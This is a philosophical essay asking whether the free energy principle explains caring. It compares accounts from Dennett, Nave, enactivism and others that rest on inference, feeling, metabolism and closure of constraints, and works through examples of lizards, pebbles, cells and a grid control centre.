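Dennett would deny that there is any fact about caring beyond the real patterns that the intentional stance picks out. He can still accept the argument's conclusion, because one as-if preference is a very thin pattern. A lizard that wants warmth, by contrast, will leave a meal to get it, take a longer route if a hawk is nearby, and stop searching once it is warm. On Dennett's view, we could add more preferences and more connections between them until it made no sense to ask whether the system really cared.

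Nave thinks no such additions would be enough. Even if we connected the control centre to every power line on Earth, installed the best predictive algorithms and had it sing about its feelings for electricity, it still would not care. This may be right, but it isn't an argument against Dennett, who would say that once the pattern is rich enough, there is nothing more to caring.

Caring doesn't always show in behaviour. Occasionally a patient wakes up during surgery but can't move because of a muscle relaxant. The pain matters enormously to the patient, although someone watching might notice nothing. Dennett could reply that the patient would scream if the muscles worked, so the pattern exists in the patient's dispositions. This is a good reply, but we know about that disposition from facts about nerves and drugs. A free-energy model fitted only to the patient's movements wouldn't show that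 the patient wanted the surgery to stop. If caring is a pattern, it has to include some of what happens inside the system, and we need to know which internal processes count.

### Does real inference make a preference the system's own?

A literalist might say that inference is decisive, so if a lizard's brain encodes a distribution over temperatures and computes with it, the preference belongs to the lizard and not to the biologist who describes it.

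But a computer can perform inference too. Engineers could run the control centre on standard active inference software and store its preference for 400 kilovolts at a known place in its memory. The preference would then be literally encoded and would cause the centre's actions. We would have no more reason than before to think a blackout mattered to the centre. The argument therefore works just as well if we replace "as-if preference" with "literally encoded preference".

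Bruineberg points out that a system whose only task is to infer the state of the world has no reason to treat one state as better than another. Free-energy theorists add motivation by giving the system an optimistic model, and Bruineberg argues that the needs of the animal's body must justify this optimism. This account involves two distributions. The first covers the states in which the animal's body is viable, and the brain has no direct access to it. The second is the brain's estimate of the first, which serves as its prior.

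An animal's encoded preference can differ from what is good for it. Suppose a lizard can digest food only above 25 °C, but a mutation has given its brain a prior centred on 15 °C. Its brain could perform its inferences perfectly, and the lizard would still starve because it couldn't digest what it ate. We can predict where this lizard will go from its encoded preference, but we have to look at its digestion to see why going there is bad for it.

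Nave raises a further difficulty for the idea that inference gives a system its purposes. In purely formal terms, we can interpret any assembly of moving parts, even a pendulum, as carrying out an algorithm. To pick out the systems that are really adding or inferring, we need to know what their operations mean or what function they perform. If so, a system must already have a purpose before it can really infer, and inference can't be the source of that purpose.

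### Does feeling supply what is missing?

Perhaps the control centre lacks feelings. *Deeply Felt Affect* (Hesp et al., 2021) suggests how an active inference agent could have something like them. The agent tracks how much confidence to place in its own model of action. This confidence, a form of precision, rises when the agent's plans work better than expected. Hesp and colleagues interpret a rise as positive feeling and a fall as negative feeling.

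If a run of good mornings doubled a lizard's precision from 1 to 2, its probability of choosing the warm rock over the burrow would rise from 0.63 to 0.74. If a run of bad mornings halved it to 0.5, the probability would fall to 0.56. A preference alone doesn't capture this difference, since two lizards may want warmth equally while one is doing much better than the other. In this model, each lizard also registers how well it is doing and behaves accordingly.

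But engineers could add the same variable to the control centre. The centre could keep a running score of how well its plans had worked, and rely on them less when the score fell. If that score is a feeling, much ordinary software has feelings. If it isn't, the variable represents one function of feelings in animals, and we still need to know what makes an animal's version felt.

The neuroscientists Mark Solms and Anil Seth both connect feeling more closely with the body. According to Solms, feelings register how well an animal is meeting its needs, which helps it cope with situations that no reflex can handle. According to Seth, emotions depend on the brain's predictions about the body's internal condition, and these predictions help keep temperature, blood sugar and the like within safe limits.

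If being cold feels bad to a lizard, then being cold matters to it. A theory that explained why lizards feel would therefore explain much of why they care. But we can't tell from an equation for regulating temperature whether the regulation feels like anything. Bruineberg also objects that Seth's approach accounts for purposes only as far as they concern controlling bodily quantities such as temperature. A marathon runner, for example, spends hours pushing several of these quantities in the wrong direction and may care very much about finishing. A defender of Seth's approach could look for some distant bodily benefit, but would need evidence that the benefit explains why the runner cares.

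### Bodies that have to rebuild themselves

The philosopher Hans Jonas looked to metabolism for the difference. As Nave recounts, Jonas thought organisms have a "needful freedom" in relation to matter. A lizard doesn't depend on any particular atoms, since it replaces them throughout its life, but it needs a continual supply of new ones.

Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, express a related idea with two definitions. A network of processes is operationally closed if each process depends on at least one other in the network and helps make at least one other possible. The network is precarious if its processes would run down without this mutual support. All three belong to the enactive tradition, which holds that organisms bring about a meaningful world through their own activity. These two properties are central to its account of how organisms do this.

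In a chapter, van Es and Kirchhoff use a pebble to show why a Markov blanket isn't enough. We can treat the molecules on the pebble's surface as its sensory states, the layer beneath them as its active states and the rest as its internal states. The sun heats the surface, and the pebble later releases heat into the air. On the free-energy account, the inside of the pebble looks as if it is inferring what happens outside. We can distinguish the pebble from a living cell only by asking which processes keep which others going.

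| System | Process | Depends on | Helps to sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble | Flow of water | None of the others | Transport, abrasion |
| Pebble | Presence of hard materials | None of the others | Abrasion |
| Pebble | Transport by the water | Flow of water | Abrasion |
| Pebble | Abrasion | All three of the others | None of the others |
| Cell | Metabolism | Exchange | Membrane-building |
| Cell | Membrane-building | Metabolism, exchange | Exchange |
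| Cell | Exchange of matter and energy with the surroundings | Membrane-building | Metabolism, membrane-building |

From any of the cell's processes, we can follow the last column back to where we started. We can't do this for the pebble, because every route ends at abrasion. The cell also makes its own boundary, whereas the Markov blanket of a free-energy model is there "by assumption", as Di Paolo and colleagues put it.

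Free-energy theorists have tried to distinguish living from nonliving things in their own terms. One proposal is to measure how much a system's internal states vary, since a bacterium's vary much more than a pebble's. Van Es replies that a beach of pebbles, each responding differently to the sun and waves, could vary as much as a bacterium does. A steady state that depends on exchanges with the surroundings isn't unique to living things either.

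Nave argues that operational closure is still too broad a criterion. The water cycle would meet it, because evaporation, rainfall and the flow of water back to the sea each depend on the others. The control centre also depends partly on its own success, since its backup generators would eventually run out if the grid failed. But its wires and chips would remain intact, and it could start again when the power returned. A cell's structures decay unless the cell keeps rebuilding them. If it stopped making an enzyme with a half-life of ten hours, only 4% of the enzyme would be left after two days. The cell needs its enzymes and membrane to direct the flow of energy that rebuilds them. Nave, drawing on work by Montévil, Moreno and Mossio, calls this closure of constraints, where a constraint is a structure that channels energy. A steam engine is also a constraint, but it can stay intact for a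 century without running.

This gives an organism a standard that doesn't depend on what it usually does. In one of Nave's examples, a bacterium ought to avoid concentrated ethanol because an organism with its makeup can't survive there. If it swims in anyway, it fails by its own standard, no matter how many other bacteria have done the same. The standard can change with the organism, so if biologists engineered the bacterium to live on ethanol, ethanol would no longer be something it ought to avoid.

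Nave develops this criticism of the free energy principle at length in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). The earlier thesis holds that caring takes more than metabolism. It says that a bacterium probably doesn't care whether it survives, since it is unlikely to be able to consider alternatives or model itself in the way caring requires. But unlike the control centre, the bacterium has something it could in principle learn to care about.

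Organisms can care about more than survival. An octopus, for example, gives up her life while guarding her eggs. Di Paolo and colleagues say that organisms acquire new norms by dealing with the world. Someone learning to make pots comes to notice differences in clay that used to mean nothing to them, and can then prepare it well or badly. In another chapter, written with Jo Bervoets, van Es explains how habits can form self-sustaining networks that need not serve metabolism. One example is a pigeon that seems to roll in the snow just for the sake of rolling.

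### Meaning in artificial agents

If habits can sustain their own norms, perhaps a machine could have norms without a metabolism. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) take up this possibility in *The Problem of Meaning*. The problem they address is that engineers have found it hard to build machines that respond, as animals do, to what is relevant in a situation. A lizard ignores most sounds, but a rustle matters if it might be a hawk, and matters less if the lizard is already under a stone. A programmer can't list every such case in advance.

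They consider a proposal from enactive researchers to build agents with self-sustaining patterns of movement and sensation, from which the agents' values and goals would arise. They argue that the free energy principle could help to model such agents, but that it needs the enactive approach to solve the problem of meaning. This fits with Kirchhoff's 2018 claim, quoted by Di Paolo and colleagues, that nothing in the principle accounts for a meaningful perspective.

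Di Paolo and colleagues doubt that the two approaches can be combined so easily. An organism may avoid a threat by changing how it interacts with its surroundings, and this may change its range of possible states. Someone who learns to drive, for example, isn't returning to a steady-state density that already existed. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that it is too soon to call the approaches incompatible. They have a point, because Di Paolo and colleagues allow that a version of the principle without a steady state might change matters, and the path version described earlier doesn't assume one. But this would only remove an obstacle to modelling a meaningful perspective, and we would still need to explain why a system has one.

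Nave's account gives less reason to think that a robot made of ordinary parts could care. Its habits might support one another, but its body would survive even if they all stopped. Enactive theorists therefore need to decide whether a habit is enough to give a system something to lose, or whether its body must also be at risk.

### What is left for free energy to explain?

Suppose an engineer builds a robot lizard with the same generative model as a living one. Both prefer warmth by 2.2 nats, have a precision of 1, and choose the same rocks. Unlike the living lizard's body, the robot's metal parts don't need rebuilding. If the living lizard cares about warmth and the robot doesn't, the free-energy model can't explain the difference, because it is the same for both.

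Suppose one living lizard prefers warmth by 2.2 nats and another by 4.6. If we have good independent evidence for these numbers, they may help explain why the second gives up more food to stay warm. So a prior preference could specify what a caring system cares about, and how much, without explaining why it cares at all.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, give free energy a supporting role of this kind. They note that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have probabilistic steady states, and that free-energy methods can't by themselves identify which of these systems produce their own boundaries. They therefore start with how a system is organized. Its parts act, decay and are replaced at different speeds, and the system is autonomous if it regenerates for itself the constraints that make it what it is. It is an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts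 with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. They introduce Markov blankets and active inference afterwards, as "derived modeling tools". On this approach, calling a cell's membrane a Markov blanket redescribes a boundary that biologists have already found by other means.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also warn defenders of accounts like Nave's that if we say living things simply have agency, without saying what observation would count against this, we have only given life a new label. They want claims about agency to specify an organization that experimenters can interfere with. For example, a biologist could block the production of one enzyme, see which other processes fail, and check whether they recover when production resumes.

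A redescription can still be useful. Van Es tried to express operational closure in terms of Markov blankets, with one around each process and another around the whole network, and had mixed results. The blankets capture how parts form a larger unit. They are less good at showing that one process sustains another, because processes can also influence each other by hindering each other. The translation also suggests that if one process stops, those that depend on it will receive very surprising inputs and stop too, until the whole network collapses. Real organisms often survive such losses because something else can take over. Van Es concludes that free energy contributes statistical detail but explains more as part of an enactive account.

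Nave also accepts that prediction is useful, but describes control as "the means, not the goal". An animal that can anticipate a cold night is better at staying alive, and the same ability might eventually help people to catch baseballs or arrange flowers.

### From needing to caring

Everything that uncontroversially cares has a metabolism, but so do yeast and moss. The uncontroversial cases also have nervous systems and a long evolutionary history, so we can't tell from the correlation which of these features is responsible for caring. Anyone who argues that it is metabolism has to explain how metabolism makes things matter to an organism.

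Nave's explanation is that an organism has to act in certain ways or cease to exist. This shows how something can be good or bad for an organism, as a drought is bad for a moss. But the moss's need for water doesn't obviously settle whether the drought matters to the moss. A candle flame needs wax and gets more by melting the wax beneath it, but we don't suppose that it minds going out. Nave can answer that the flame doesn't have to rebuild decaying structures. That is a real difference, but we would still like to know why having to rebuild its parts should make anything matter to a system.

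To test the idea, suppose engineers replaced the control centre's wires and chips with materials that crumbled within a day unless the centre used its own power to repair them. It would then have to keep the grid running or fall apart for good. By Nave's standard, it would now have something it could learn to care about. Someone who already doubted that the centre could care may think the change has made it less reliable without making it any more capable of caring.

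The opposite change raises doubt about whether caring requires metabolism. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced a woman's cells with durable parts that kept her brain working exactly as before. It is hard to believe that she would stop caring about her children when the last cell was gone. Nave could reply that the woman's caring began in a body that had to rebuild itself, but then metabolism would explain how her caring began, not what it consisted in after the replacement.

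Neither case is possible yet, and our intuitions about them may be unreliable. Anaesthesia provides a real comparison, between the patient who woke up during surgery and another who stayed unconscious throughout. Both were metabolizing the whole time, and the operation could have gone badly for either. Metabolism may explain why both had something to lose, but it doesn't explain why only the patient who woke up minded being cut.
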